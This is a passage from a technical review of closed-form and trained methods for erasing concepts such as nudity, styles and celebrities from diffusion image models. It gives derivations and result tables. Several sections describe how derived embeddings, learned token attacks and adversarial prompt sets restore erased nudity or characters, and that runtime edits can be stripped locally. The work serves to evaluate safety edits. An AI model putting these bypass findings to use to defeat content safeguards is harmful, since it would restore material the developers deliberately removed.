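This is a convex quadratic function of W, and its minimum lies where the derivative is zero:

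Σ_i (W c_i − W₀ c_i*) c_iᵀ + Σ_j (W p_j − W₀ p_j) p_jᵀ + λ (W − W₀) = 0

Moving the terms with W₀ to the right-hand side gives

W M = W₀ (Σ_i c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_j p_j p_jᵀ + λI), where M = Σ_i c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_j p_j p_jᵀ + λI

and multiplying both sides by M⁻¹ gives W. Each listed embedding adds at most one to the rank of M, which has 768 rows, so short lists alone would leave M without an inverse. The λ term guarantees one. With no preserved embeddings, the formula reduces to that of TIME, an earlier method for changing a model's default assumptions, such as that roses are red.

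For a single erased embedding c, rearranging the solution shows what the edit does to any input x:

W x = W₀ (x + s(x) (c* − c)), where s(x) = cᵀ M⁻¹ x

The new matrix maps x to what the old matrix would produce if an amount s(x) of c were replaced with c* in x. Ideally, s(x) is 1 when x is c and 0 when x is any preserved embedding. For any other x, s(x) depends on how x relates to the listed embeddings.

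Suppose c = (1, 0, 0), c* = (0, 0, 1) and λ = 0.1, and take two other inputs, p = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and y = (0, 1, 0).

| Edit | s(c) | s(p) | s(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing preserved | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0 |
| p preserved by least squares | 0.87 | 0.07 | −0.56 |
| p preserved exactly | 1 | 0 | −0.75 |

With nothing preserved, the edit also alters p, which overlaps with c, but leaves y unchanged because y is at right angles to c. If y is the embedding of a prompt that produces nudity without resembling the word "nudity", the edited model will still produce nudity from that prompt.

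Preserving p protects it almost completely, but y changes even though it is on neither list. This happens because p = 0.6c + 0.8y and W is linear, so the output for p can stay the same only if a change in the output for y compensates for the change at c. The new matrix treats y as (0.56, 1, −0.56), so y has gained some of the unwanted direction.

The expression in brackets, x + s(x)(c* − c), doesn't involve W₀, so it is the same for every key and value matrix in all 16 layers. UCE is therefore equivalent to one fixed linear edit of the prompt embedding. This edit acts at all 77 positions. But Gandikota and colleagues take c from the last word piece of the concept's name, so the edit changes the end-of-text embeddings only to the extent that they correlate with c. This may be why, in the TRCE tests described earlier, adversarial prompts succeeded much more often against an edit based on word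 vectors than against one based on end-of-text embeddings.

UCE works well on ordinary prompts that name an object. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten object classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, without designating any concepts to preserve. A classifier's accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.2% to 2.6% on average, while accuracy on the other nine rose from 78.2% to 79.8%.

Erasing hundreds of artists at once damaged the model. Gandikota and colleagues erased part of a list of 1,000 artists and preserved the rest. With 100 erased, the CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 31.3 to 30.1. With 500 erased, it was 21.1, and FID had risen from 14.5 to 72.4. The edit may have left too few dimensions for everything else. If an edit sends 500 linearly independent embeddings exactly to "art", it maps the differences between them to zero, which removes 499 of the 768 dimensions. Everything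 else the model has to distinguish, including the other 500 artists, must fit into the remaining 269.

### Embeddings that still evoke the concept

After UCE redirects "nudity" to the empty prompt, the word produces landscapes and other unrelated pictures. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, asked whether some other embedding could take its place. They looked for a vector c′ whose keys and values in the edited model match those that c had in the original, by minimizing

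Σ_l ‖W_l c′ − W₀,l c‖² + μ ‖c′‖²

where l runs over all the key and value matrices. This problem also has a closed-form solution:

c′ = (μI + Σ_l W_lᵀ W_l)⁻¹ (Σ_l W_lᵀ W₀,l) c

When they gave the edited model c′ directly, it drew nude figures again.

The algebra of UCE explains this result. The edit has the form W = W₀T, where T is the same matrix in every layer. T generally has an inverse, because the λ term keeps s(c) below 1, so the edit shrinks the unwanted direction instead of deleting it. When it does, the input c′ = T⁻¹c gives W c′ = W₀ c in every layer. In the example with nothing preserved, T maps (11, 0, −10) to (1, 0, 0), so this input has exactly the effect that c had before the edit. But there may be no prompt that produces c′, because the text encoder's outputs cover only part of the space.

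Gong and colleagues built a method called RECE on this finding. It erases c′ in the same way as c, derives another vector from the new matrices, and repeats. The penalty μ favors short vectors, because erasing them does less damage to other concepts. For nudity, the first three derived vectors still produced nude figures and later ones did not, so they stopped after three rounds. On the full I2P set, NudeNet's detections fell from 646 in the unmodified model to 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE.

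An edit based on a single word can miss part of a concept. Gong and colleagues generated 60 pictures from the prompt "nudity" in the original model, and NudeNet detected 89 female body parts and one male body part. On I2P, UCE reduced detections of female nudity by 82% but male nudity by only 52%. RECE reduced them by 96% and 82%, respectively. Both methods start from the embedding of "nudity", so they mainly cover the pictures that this word tends to produce.

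### Projection within cross-attention

Das Biswas, Roy and Roy (2025), in *CURE*, replace UCE's substitute with a projection. They encode prompts for the unwanted concept and decompose the resulting vectors into directions u_k with singular values σ_k. Each direction's share of the total is r_k = σ_k² / Σσ², and its weight is

f(r) = αr / ((α − 1)r + 1)

The operator P_f = Σ_k f(r_k) u_k u_kᵀ then extracts the unwanted content. A similar operator P_r, computed from concepts to keep, restores what the two sets share:

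W = W₀ (I − P_f + P_f P_r)

The parameter α sets the strength of the removal. A direction with half of the total loses 67% of its component at α = 2 and 83% at α = 5, while one with 5% loses 10% and 21%. As α grows, P_f approaches the orthogonal projection onto the span of the concept's vectors.

Das Biswas and colleagues varied the strength while erasing "cat" and used GPT-4o to recognize the animals in the pictures.

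| α | Cats still recognized | Other animals recognized |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 96% |
| 2 | 8% | 94% |
| 5 | 6% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 85% |
| Full orthogonal projection | 0% | 52% |

The test was demanding because the other animals included close relatives of cats, such as tigers and lions. Removing the strongest directions was enough to eliminate most cats with little damage to the other animals. Going from α = 1,000 to the full projection removed no more cats but greatly reduced recognition of the other animals. The weakest directions in the span of a concept's vectors can therefore matter much more to other concepts than to the one being erased.

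For nudity, Das Biswas and colleagues set α to 5 and kept no other concepts. The edit is then I − P_f, which builds a partial projection of the prompt embedding into the weights. It reduced detections on I2P from 646 to 11. Das Biswas and colleagues report the same counts as Gong and colleagues for the unmodified model (646) and RECE (66). But they report 126 for UCE where Gong and colleagues report 186, so the comparison between methods is less exact than it looks.

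AdaVD moves the projection from the embedding to the value vectors. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, reason that keys mostly set a picture's layout and values its content, so they leave the keys alone. In each layer, they compute the value vector t of the last word piece in the concept's name, and at every position except the start marker they replace the prompt's value vector v with

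v_new = v − δ · (v · t / t · t) t

With δ = 1, this is an orthogonal projection. AdaVD instead computes δ using a sigmoid of the cosine between v and t, so it removes little from tokens only weakly related to the concept.

The change of space matters because W_V stretches some directions of the embedding and shrinks others. The dot product of two value vectors is cᵀ W_Vᵀ W_V x, so two words with overlapping embeddings may have nearly perpendicular values in one layer but not in another. Unlike a fixed matrix applied to the prompt embedding, AdaVD can adapt to these differences, since t varies by layer and δ by token.

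When AdaVD erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the CLIP score for Snoopy prompts fell from 28.5 to 20.3. FID between the original and edited pictures of five other subjects ranged from 2.3 to 8.6, compared with 18.3 to 34.7 for the next best method. But AdaVD runs during generation, so a local user can remove it.

### Protecting other concepts

In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attribute much of UCE's damage to least squares. The W that minimizes the total error need not satisfy any single constraint exactly, just as a line of best fit need not pass through any of its points. In the notation above, the edit changes the output for a preserved embedding p by s(p)/s(c) times as much as it changes the output for c. Their theorem gives a lower bound of this kind on the damage.

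Their method requires the change to be exactly zero at every preserved embedding and minimizes the erasure error under that condition. If u is the part of c at right angles to all the preserved embeddings, the solution is

W − W₀ = W₀ (c* − c) uᵀ / ‖u‖²

Another projection gives the substitute c*, which is the part of c that lies in the span of several safe concepts. This choice keeps the change small.

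In the last row of the earlier example, exact preservation leaves p unchanged and moves c all the way to its substitute, but it changes y more than UCE does. The more of c lies within the span of the preserved embeddings, the shorter u becomes, and because ‖u‖² is in the denominator, the change to other inputs grows. If c lies entirely within that span, no permitted edit can change its output. Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem by dropping the weakest directions of the preserved set, but preservation is then no longer exact.

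Preservation was imperfect in practice even without this step. Zhang and colleagues point out that position vectors and context make the embedding of "church" in a full prompt differ from the listed embedding, and the guarantee doesn't cover this difference.

In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) rotate the key and value vectors instead of adding a correction to the matrices. In the small experiment that motivated this, halving all the weights made little difference to pictures of cats, while a small rotation shared by the whole layer changed the cat into something else. Rotating each column of the matrix separately ruined the picture. They conclude that direction carries meaning, length matters little, and the angles between columns have to stay the same.

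Their edit is W = R W₀, where R is orthogonal. To find R, they put the original outputs for all listed embeddings in a matrix A and the desired outputs in a matrix B, then minimize ‖RA − B‖², which is the classical Procrustes problem. If the singular value decomposition of BAᵀ is UΣVᵀ, the solution is R = UVᵀ. When erasing many concepts, they turn the erased subspace as a whole toward the subspace of the substitutes, because matching every vector to its own substitute creates conflicts. To protect everything else, they add the average of eeᵀ over the embeddings e of all tokens in 30,000 COCO captions.

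A rotation keeps every length and angle among the vectors, so it removes no information. A linear probe trained on the rotated keys and values would detect the concept as well as one trained on the originals. The concept can still disappear from ordinary pictures, because the rest of the denoiser was trained with the old directions.

Sun and colleagues also tested robustness on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the share of attempts that produced nudity, and the CLIP score on COCO captions.

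| Method | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 52% | 63% | 98% | 26.3 |
| UCE | 24% | 38% | 39% | 26.2 |
| RECE | 14% | 20% | 18% | 26.0 |
| Orthogonal Concept Erasure | 11% | 12% | 5% | 26.3 |
| The same, also erasing derived embeddings | 5% | 1% | 0% | 26.1 |

The low rates may be partly due to each matrix having its own rotation. UCE applies the same T everywhere, so a single vector can restore the concept in all layers. With a different rotation in each matrix, generally no single vector can do this exactly. But the adversarial prompts come from fixed collections, and an attack designed for the rotated model could succeed more often.

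Closed-form edits become less effective in larger models. In *EMPTY SPACE*, Novello and Tonello (2026) used UCE to remove Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion XL, but a CLIP classifier still recognized the style in 86% of pictures. They attribute this to the model's larger key and value matrices, which have 340 million parameters, compared with 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and could spread a concept over many weights. The formula gives some reason to doubt this, because s(x) doesn't depend on the size or number of the matrices. Stable Diffusion XL also receives a pooled text embedding outside cross-attention, which edits to keys and values don't affect.

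SPACE adds a penalty on the absolute values of all the weights to UCE's objective. The penalty rules out a one-step solution, so SPACE alternates between a gradient step and a shrinking step that sets small weights to zero. In under two minutes, 80% to 90% of the weights are zero. On I2P, the number of pictures with nudity fell from 61 to 16, compared with 37 for UCE.

However, the penalty applies to the whole matrix, not just the change, so SPACE also deletes weights that other concepts use. After it erased Van Gogh, recognition of Picasso's style fell from 100% to 58%. Novello and Tonello show that the same number of steps without the penalty does not remove Van Gogh, so sparsity matters. Measuring how much of the effect is specific to the chosen concept would require comparing SPACE with equally heavy, untargeted pruning.

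### What the edits reveal about keys and values

Most of these papers also tested UCE, so we can use it as a common reference. Each cell below gives the result for the unmodified model, then UCE, then the method in the first column. Percentages are the share of pictures in which a classifier recognized the requested concept.

| Method | Model and prompts | Erased concept | Other content |
|---|---|---|---|
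| RECE | SD 1.4, all I2P prompts | 646, 186, 66 detections | CLIP score on COCO 31.3, 31.3, 31.0 |
| AdaVD | SD 1.4, Snoopy templates | CLIP score 28.5, not tested, 20.3 | FID 2.3 to 8.6 for five other subjects |
| CURE | SD 1.4, ten object names | 78.2%, 2.6%, 1.3% | 78.2%, 79.8%, 79.6% |
| Double Projections | SD 1.4, the same ten objects | 85.9%, 7.8%, 0.8% | 85.9%, 79.2%, 83.5% |
| Orthogonal Concept Erasure | SD 1.4, 100 celebrities | 99.2%, 58.7%, 3.4% | 97.5%, 76.8%, 94.4% |
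| SPACE | SDXL, Van Gogh prompts | 100%, 86%, 72% | 99.6%, 97.2%, 82.4% for five other styles |

UCE's results vary between papers. After UCE had erased golf balls, Zhang and colleagues still recognized them in 56% of pictures, while Gandikota and colleagues recognized them in 0.8%. Such differences make some of the later methods' improvements over UCE uncertain.

Low rates on named concepts are weaker evidence for concept directions than they seem. A linear map can send any set of linearly independent vectors to any chosen outputs. A few dozen embeddings in 768 dimensions will almost always be independent, so the same formula could redirect an arbitrary list such as "boat", "Tuesday" and "Picasso". Success on the listed names shows that their embeddings are distinct, but not that everything that evokes a concept shares a direction.

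Prompts that are not on the list are a better test. UCE used a single vector for nudity but removed 71% of nudity detections on I2P, whose prompts mostly describe scenes without using that word. Much of what the denoiser uses to draw nudity must therefore correlate with that vector. RECE's three extra vectors raised the reduction to 90%. These results agree with the vocabulary experiments on the prompt embedding, where a few directions also accounted for most ordinary cases.

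UCE failed badly with 100 celebrities. RECE erased all 100, but recognition of other celebrities fell to 21.8% and the CLIP score on COCO fell from 26.6 to 12.9, so the images largely no longer matched their prompts. Orthogonal Concept Erasure succeeded with the same keys and values, so these must distinguish the erased celebrities from the others well enough. The earlier failures therefore came from how UCE and RECE used this information, rather than from a limit of the representation.

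Artistic styles seem less distinct. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists, they had to preserve at least 500 others to keep artists in neither group almost unchanged. If each style had its own direction at right angles to the others, they would not have needed to preserve any.

All these methods except AdaVD edit keys and values together, so their results can't show which of the two carries a concept. AdaVD's results suggest that changing only the values is enough to remove a character such as Snoopy. The Ring-A-Bell results show that adversarial prompts can still produce nudity after an edit that prevents it for most ordinary prompts.

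### Diffusion transformers and autoregressive models

FLUX processes text and images jointly, without separate cross-attention layers, so Zhang et al. and Sun et al. apply their formulas to embedding layers at the text input. In Zhang et al.'s tests on FLUX, a classifier recognized the ten objects in 90.6% of pictures before erasure, 23.9% after UCE and 1.0% after Double Projections. Accuracy on the other objects fell by only 2.2 percentage points with UCE and 0.6 with Double Projections. UCE removed five objects completely but left churches, gas pumps and golf balls recognizable in 63% to 76% of pictures.

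Editing the input avoids the mismatch caused by position vectors, which may explain why Double Projections preserved other objects better in FLUX than in Stable Diffusion 1.4. But these tests used prompts that name the object, and editing the input may work less well on a concept that later layers build from context. Sun and colleagues show examples of erasing sexual content, a character, a style and a celebrity in FLUX.1 dev.

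Kumar and colleagues agree that closed-form edits work across architectures but find that they tend to reduce picture quality, especially when a developer removes concepts one after another. A weak edit leaves traces of the concept, but strengthening it damages the picture. With UCE, damage could accumulate because a second edit takes the already edited matrix as its W₀ and so preserves the first edit's errors.

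Their own method, BLOCK, needs some training. It replaces the narrow layer at the text input with a transcoder, a small network trained to reproduce that layer's output:

z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc), y = W_dec z + b_dec

TopK keeps the largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, so each input activates only a few of many features. BLOCK finds the features that respond to the unwanted concept and redirects them. The active features depend on the input, so BLOCK doesn't have to remove the same subspace from every prompt. BLOCK trains only the replaced layer, so training takes little compute even for a model with 12 billion parameters. On FLUX, BLOCK removed styles up to 21 percentage points more accurately than the methods Kumar and colleagues compared it with.

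They also tested BLOCK on two sizes of Infinity, which is autoregressive but uses text through cross-attention, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 does. UCE's formula should therefore apply to Infinity's key and value matrices in much the same way, because the derivation relies only on those matrices being linear and doesn't depend on whether the network removes noise or predicts the next part of the picture.

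## Styles, characters and nudity compared

In the experiments on keys and values, one method removed 100 celebrities without much harm to others, while artists' styles were hard to separate from one another. Some kinds of concept may separate better than others, but two papers give opposite accounts of which. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, argue that broad concepts such as sexual or violent content are harder to erase than a single character because they take so many forms. Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025), in *SuMa*, argue that characters and other narrow concepts are harder because they lie close to things the model should keep.

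### Breadth and closeness

Both accounts can be right, because a concept's breadth and its closeness to other concepts cause different failures. Suppose a broad concept has 16 forms, each with its own direction at right angles to the others. The average of these directions has a cosine of 1/√16 = 0.25 with each form's direction, so projecting it out removes only 6% of each form's squared length. Suppose instead that a character has a single direction, with a cosine of 0.9 to the direction of a similar character. Projecting out the first character's direction removes that character completely but also shortens the second to √(1 − 0.81) = 0.44 of its length.

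Nudity has both problems, since it takes many forms and is close to swimwear and classical sculpture. Adding directions to cover more of these forms can make the second problem worse, because each new direction may overlap with something harmless.

The two papers also use different tests. Cai and colleagues test styles and characters only with prompt templates that name them. Nguyen and colleagues also find narrow concepts easy to erase when they test with such prompts. They applied seven methods to ten narrow concepts, and a classifier recognized the erased concept in at most 18% of pictures. They find erasure difficult when someone searches for inputs that restore the concept and the developer also wants to preserve picture quality.

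### Covering a broad concept with prototypes

Cai and colleagues use violence as an example of a broad concept that is hard to remove. SAFREE and TRCE removed blood from pictures but often left gunfights and riots. The method Cai and colleagues propose represents each broad concept by 16 prototypes, each standing for one typical form of the concept.

The method starts with 400 prompts for the concept and a counterpart to each that leaves the concept out, for example by replacing nudity with casual clothing. It generates four pictures from each prompt and four from its counterpart, using the same random seeds, and subtracts CLIP's image vectors for the counterparts from those for the originals. The subtraction cancels much of what the pictures share, such as the setting and lighting. A clustering algorithm then sorts the differences into 16 groups, and the mean of each group is a prototype.

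The denoiser can't take an image vector as input, so Cai and colleagues adjust a short sequence of artificial token embeddings until CLIP's text vector for the sequence points in nearly the same direction as the prototype. For each prompt, the method selects the sequence p whose text vector is most similar to the prompt's and steers the denoiser away from it by subtracting β (Φ(z_t, p) − Φ(z_t, ∅)) from the guided prediction, where β sets the strength. If no similarity reaches a threshold, it subtracts nothing. Because at most one prototype acts on each prompt, the method can cover many forms of a concept without removing a large subspace each time. Projecting out the span of all 16 prototypes would remove every combination of them from every prompt.

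With 16 prototypes, the method reduced the share of I2P pictures that the Q16 classifier labelled inappropriate to 5.2%, from 35.6% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The rate was 8.8% for SAFREE. TRCE reached 5.7% without prototypes, so broad concepts can be covered in other ways. The method also lowered the success rate of adversarial prompts to between 6.7% and 14.5% on three fixed collections, but its FID was worse than SAFREE's (45.1 compared with 36.3).

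Varying the number of prototypes gives more direct evidence about breadth. On the sexual prompts in I2P, NudeNet's detection rate fell gradually as the number of prototypes rose from one, with a marked improvement at 16. Larger numbers recovered some of the lost CLIP score while still suppressing the concept. The pattern was similar for shocking content. The improvement could come from a closer match between the prototype and the prompt, as Cai and colleagues believe, or from more prompts reaching the threshold for an edit. It can't come from subtracting several prototypes at once, since only one acts at a time.

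The method uses one prototype for each style and two for each character. These numbers rest on a judgment of how broad the concepts are, and the experiment that varied the number of prototypes covered only sexual and shocking content. That experiment therefore supports the view that broad concepts need several directions, but not that narrow ones need only one or two.

### Mapping a narrow concept onto its neighbors

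Nguyen and colleagues found that even narrow concepts can require several directions. They used textual inversion to learn artificial words for five concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, then erased one of the words with AC. Other words from the same training run, which had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the erased word, also stopped producing the concept. But textual inversion on the edited model found a new word that restored the concept, and its cosine similarity with the earlier words was only 0.3 to 0.4.

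Nguyen and colleagues repeated this several times and then erased the first few words together with STEREO, a robust erasure method. After they erased two words, CCE, an attack that learns a new word, still succeeded in 85.3% of attempts. After they erased three, it succeeded in 3.2%. Later words had an average cosine above 0.6 with the span of the first three, so they propose that erasing a subspace also erases every word at least this close to it.

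Another of their experiments shows that this rule is incomplete. They found one vector with a cosine above 0.6 to each of the three words. Erasing it disabled all three, but the model remained vulnerable to attack, so the words must contain something that this vector lacks.

SuMa (Subspace Mapping) uses such words to build two subspaces. It erases the concept's name, learns a word that restores the concept, erases that word, and repeats. In each round it saves an early version of the word after 50 training steps and the final version after 500. The final version produces the concept, while the early one produces something more general, such as a robot instead of R2-D2. SuMa puts each version in a short prompt, encodes the prompt, and multiplies the result by a layer's key or value matrix. The outputs for the final versions span the target subspace, and those for the early versions span the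 reference subspace.

The edit then moves the target subspace into the reference subspace. With t_j for the encoded final versions, r_j for the early ones and P for the projection onto the reference subspace, SuMa adjusts W to reduce

Σ_j ‖(I − P) W t_j‖² + Σ_j ‖(I − P) W r_j‖²

The first sum is zero when all the target outputs lie in the reference subspace. The second starts at zero and keeps the early versions where they are. Nguyen and colleagues chose to map the target to early versions because they are closer to it than the ordinary general word. For R2-D2, the distance was 0.64 from the early version and 1.23 from the ordinary word, so mapping to the early version changes the model less.

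The destination can also be too close to the target. Any part of the target that already lies in the reference subspace adds nothing to the first sum, so that sum does not lead the edit to remove it. When Nguyen and colleagues took the early version after 70 steps, CCE succeeded in 37% to 83% of attempts, depending on the kind of concept, compared with 5% to 17% after 50 steps.

Mapping the subspaces was also not enough by itself, since CCE still succeeded in 29% to 76% of attempts, most often for Van Gogh's style and for celebrities. The full method adds AC's objective, which trains the same matrices to match the concept's noise prediction to that of a general term. This lowered the rates to between 3% and 19%. So even for narrow concepts, controlling only the keys and values of a few learned words left much of the denoiser's ability to draw the concept intact.

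The table shows success rates for the full method on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Unlike CCE, UnlearnDiffAtk can only combine existing tokens. The unmodified model has an FID of 17.0.

| Concepts erased | CCE against AdvUnlearn | CCE against STEREO | CCE against SuMa | UnlearnDiffAtk against SuMa | FID, STEREO | FID, SuMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three subclasses, such as English springer | 76% | 5% | 12% | 8% | 27.3 | 18.3 |
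| Three celebrities | 77% | 2% | 9% | 18% | 26.3 | 17.9 |
| Van Gogh's style | 83% | 0% | 5% | 7% | 28.0 | 17.2 |
| Three instances, such as R2-D2 | 95% | 3% | 17% | 19% | 27.0 | 22.3 |

SuMa is slightly less robust than STEREO but produces much better images. Individual characters and other instances were the hardest to erase, with the highest attack success rates and the worst FID. But FID was computed on COCO captions, so it barely measures damage to the concepts most similar to the erased one.

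SuMa doesn't suit nudity because textual inversion reaches nudity within the first few steps, leaving no more general version for SuMa to map it to. Nguyen and colleagues instead recommend DUO, which trains the model to prefer a picture edited to add clothes over the nude original. In their tests, CCE attacks on DUO succeeded in 7% of attempts for nudity and 65% to 92% for narrow concepts, with similar FID.

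This is the closest either paper comes to testing broad and narrow concepts under the same conditions, and it favors the view that closeness matters more under attack. Nguyen and colleagues attribute DUO's failure to how little pictures of Grumpy Cat, a famous pet, differ from pictures of other cats. When they used a dog as the replacement, other cats turned into dogs too. However, DUO's developers designed it for unsafe content, so the method may explain part of the gap.

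Breadth and closeness cause different failures, but the difference between the two papers doesn't match that distinction exactly. Closeness explains why SuMa needs a nearby destination. Three learned words are needed because of a coverage problem, which affects narrow concepts too.

### Damage to neighboring concepts

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, measured closeness more directly. Their benchmark, EraseBench, pairs each concept to erase with paraphrases that should disappear and related concepts that should stay. For example, after erasing "cat", they prompt for kittens and tigers. They applied five methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated ten pictures for each of at least ten prompts per concept, and used CLIP to identify what the pictures showed. One method, Receler, adds small layers trained against adversarial prompts.

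The averages below cover 10 objects and 15 artists. The "style described" column gives results for prompts that describe an erased artist's style without naming the artist.

| Method | Erased object | Similar objects | Erased artist | Style described | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 86.5% | 85.0% | 72.3% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 21.1% | 52.2% | 61.0% |
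| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 61.9% | 40.3% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 20.2% | 36.7% | 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 14.5% | 37.4% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 8.7% | 45.3% | 22.8% |

UCE damages neighboring concepts least, but it is also the least effective at erasing objects. With every method, erasing a style damages similar artists proportionally more than erasing an object damages similar objects, and at least 36% of the described styles remain recognizable. Artists may be closer to their neighbors than objects are, which could explain the greater damage, but nobody has measured the two distances on a common scale.

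Erasing a concept can leave close variants intact or damage related concepts. After AdvUnlearn erased "cat", the model still drew tigers in 99% of cases, but it also drew kittens in 87%. Receler almost eliminated kittens but reduced tigers from 100% to 27%. Pictures of unrelated objects (houses and hot air balloons) remained recognizable in every case after the removal of cats, goats or seals.

Some of the damage depends more on associations between words than on visual similarity. A lock doesn't look much like a key, but erasing "lock" reduced recognition of keys from 98% to between 30% and 83%. The two words often occur together, so their embeddings or the denoiser's responses to them may overlap.

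Recognition rates also don't measure damage to pictures that still show the right subject. In a human study, most of the 11 participants preferred the unmodified model's pictures of neighboring concepts to the UCE-edited model's, and they saw fewer distortions in the unmodified model's pictures.

As Amara and colleagues added more of the cat's relatives to the list of concepts to preserve, pictures of those animals improved, but the model gradually started generating cats again. This is consistent with the algebra of exact preservation, in which an edit can't remove the part of a concept that lies in the span of the preserved ones.

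The choice of replacement affects neighbors too. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) erased ten concepts with five types of replacement while keeping the rest of the method fixed. Replacements far from the target, such as a chair for a cat, suppressed the target most but did the most damage. Near-synonyms did the least damage but hardly suppressed the target. With every type, neighbors lost six to ten times as much of their original score as randomly chosen concepts.

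Zhang and colleagues recommend replacing the target with a sibling, a concept from the same category that lacks the target's defining features, and adding other siblings to the list of concepts to preserve. They tested this on nine objects with SPEED, a method that edits weights by formula. On average, CLIP still recognized the target 0.5% of the time, compared with 35.6% when they used a fixed general replacement. It recognized neighbors slightly more often, 92.5% of the time compared with 91.6%. Part of the damage in other experiments may therefore come from a poor choice of replacement rather than from concepts that can't be separated.

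According to *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026), interference between domains becomes more noticeable when a developer erases many concepts at once, so erasing celebrities can impair the model's pictures of objects.

### Comparing the kinds of concept

The SPEED experiment is also a small test of breadth under ordinary prompts. With the general replacement, the edited model still drew dogs in 74.5% of cases but corgis in only 8%. A breed is narrower than a species, so this fits the account of Cai and colleagues. But cats remained in 92% of cases and pigs in 0.5%, and breadth can't explain that difference because the two categories seem about equally broad.

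To compare larger groups, Zhang and colleagues traced about 100 concepts each from objects, celebrities and artistic styles. They inserted one cross-attention layer at a time from an edited model into the original and recorded how much the target's score fell. They then summarized how evenly the 16 layers shared the total effect. If p_i is layer i's share, the measure is

D = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i) / 16

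The measure of how evenly layers contribute equals 1 when all 16 contribute equally and 1/16 when only one contributes. It averaged 0.66 for styles, 0.63 for objects and 0.23 for celebrities, equivalent to about ten layers contributing equally for styles and objects and fewer than four for celebrities. After erasure with various replacements, celebrities kept 7% of their original score, compared with 81% for objects and 86% for styles.

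The real gap is probably much smaller, because the categories were probably scored with different metrics. Working back from the published averages gives an original score of about 0.3 for styles and objects, which is typical of CLIP, and 0.95 for celebrities, which is close to the accuracy of a celebrity detector used elsewhere in the paper. A CLIP score stays well above zero even when the picture is unrelated to the text, while a detector's accuracy can fall to zero. Comparisons within each category avoid this problem. In these, concepts with effects spread over more layers tend to be harder to erase, with correlations of about 0.4 between spread and remaining score.

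There is better evidence that styles overlap more than characters do. AdaVD, which projects value vectors, removed Snoopy with little change to other subjects. But when Cai and colleagues used it to erase Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso together, it changed pictures in other styles by 0.74 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, and pictures in the erased styles by 0.75. Their own method, which uses one prototype for each style, changed other styles by 0.18 and the erased ones by 0.44. It was the most selective of the methods they compared, though most of the others changed the erased styles more.

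Characters and celebrities therefore seem to separate best when a prompt names them, while styles seem to separate less well even when named. The vocabulary experiments on the prompt embedding showed that nudity has a few strong shared directions, but it also takes many forms that those directions don't capture. The order changes under attack, and individual characters can be among the hardest concepts to remove without damage.

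### Concepts without an agreed boundary

There is little question about what counts as R2-D2 when erasing it, but published work disagrees about what counts as nudity. Amara and colleagues list the Venus de Milo as something a model should still be able to draw after nudity is removed. But four of Cai and colleagues' 16 prototypes for sexual content correspond to artistic or stylized pictures, including sculptural nudes, and three correspond to underwear and swimwear. A model could therefore succeed by one standard and fail by the other with the same pictures.

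Automated classifiers also disagree. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three classifiers, including a version of NudeNet, on 143 artworks that social media platforms had censored. The classifiers flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of the works as unsafe, and all three agreed on only 60. On 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, they flagged between 7.4% and 35.8%. Two of the classifiers, including NudeNet, flagged female nudes more often than male ones.

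Riccio and colleagues count every flagged artwork as an error because they assume artistic nudity is safe. They acknowledge that scholars disagree about this. Some hold that art and pornography are mutually exclusive, while others see a gray area between them, and some artists deliberately work in that area. One dictionary definition they quote depends on whether the maker intended to arouse the viewer, which a picture may not reveal.

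Medical pictures raise the same problem. An anatomical drawing or a photograph of a surgical scar can show the same body parts as pornography. A developer of software for medical students would want to keep them, while a developer of a children's drawing app might not. Other broad concepts also include medical and everyday subjects. Cai and colleagues' prototypes for self-harm include pills and hospital corridors, and five of the 16 for illegal activity concern graffiti and wall painting, which can be legal.

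The choice of boundary changes the direction that an eraser removes. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector records nudity and the second records whether the picture is a painting. Four equally common prompts then have these vectors:

| Prompt | Original vector | After removing nudity in photographs only |
|---|---|---|
| Nude photograph | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Nude painting | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
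| Clothed photograph | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Clothed painting | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

If all nudity is unwanted, the difference between the average unwanted and average allowed vectors is (1, 0), and projecting it out removes only nudity. If nudity is acceptable in paintings, the difference is (2/3, −2/3). Projecting this out leaves the nude painting unchanged, as intended, but makes the nude photograph and the clothed painting identical. The projection therefore damages the clothed painting, which was allowed, even though a probe can perfectly separate the nude photograph from the other three prompts.

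A nonlinear method could apply the more permissive rule without this damage. It would still need examples labeled as acceptable or unacceptable, and the label for a nude in a medical textbook or a museum depends on who will use the model and for what.

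## How adversarial prompts recover an erased concept

An edited model can pass every test with ordinary prompts and still generate the erased concept from some other input. This is largely because an erasure method constrains only a small part of the embedding space, while the denoiser can produce similar pictures from many other parts.

### Why blocking some inputs leaves others

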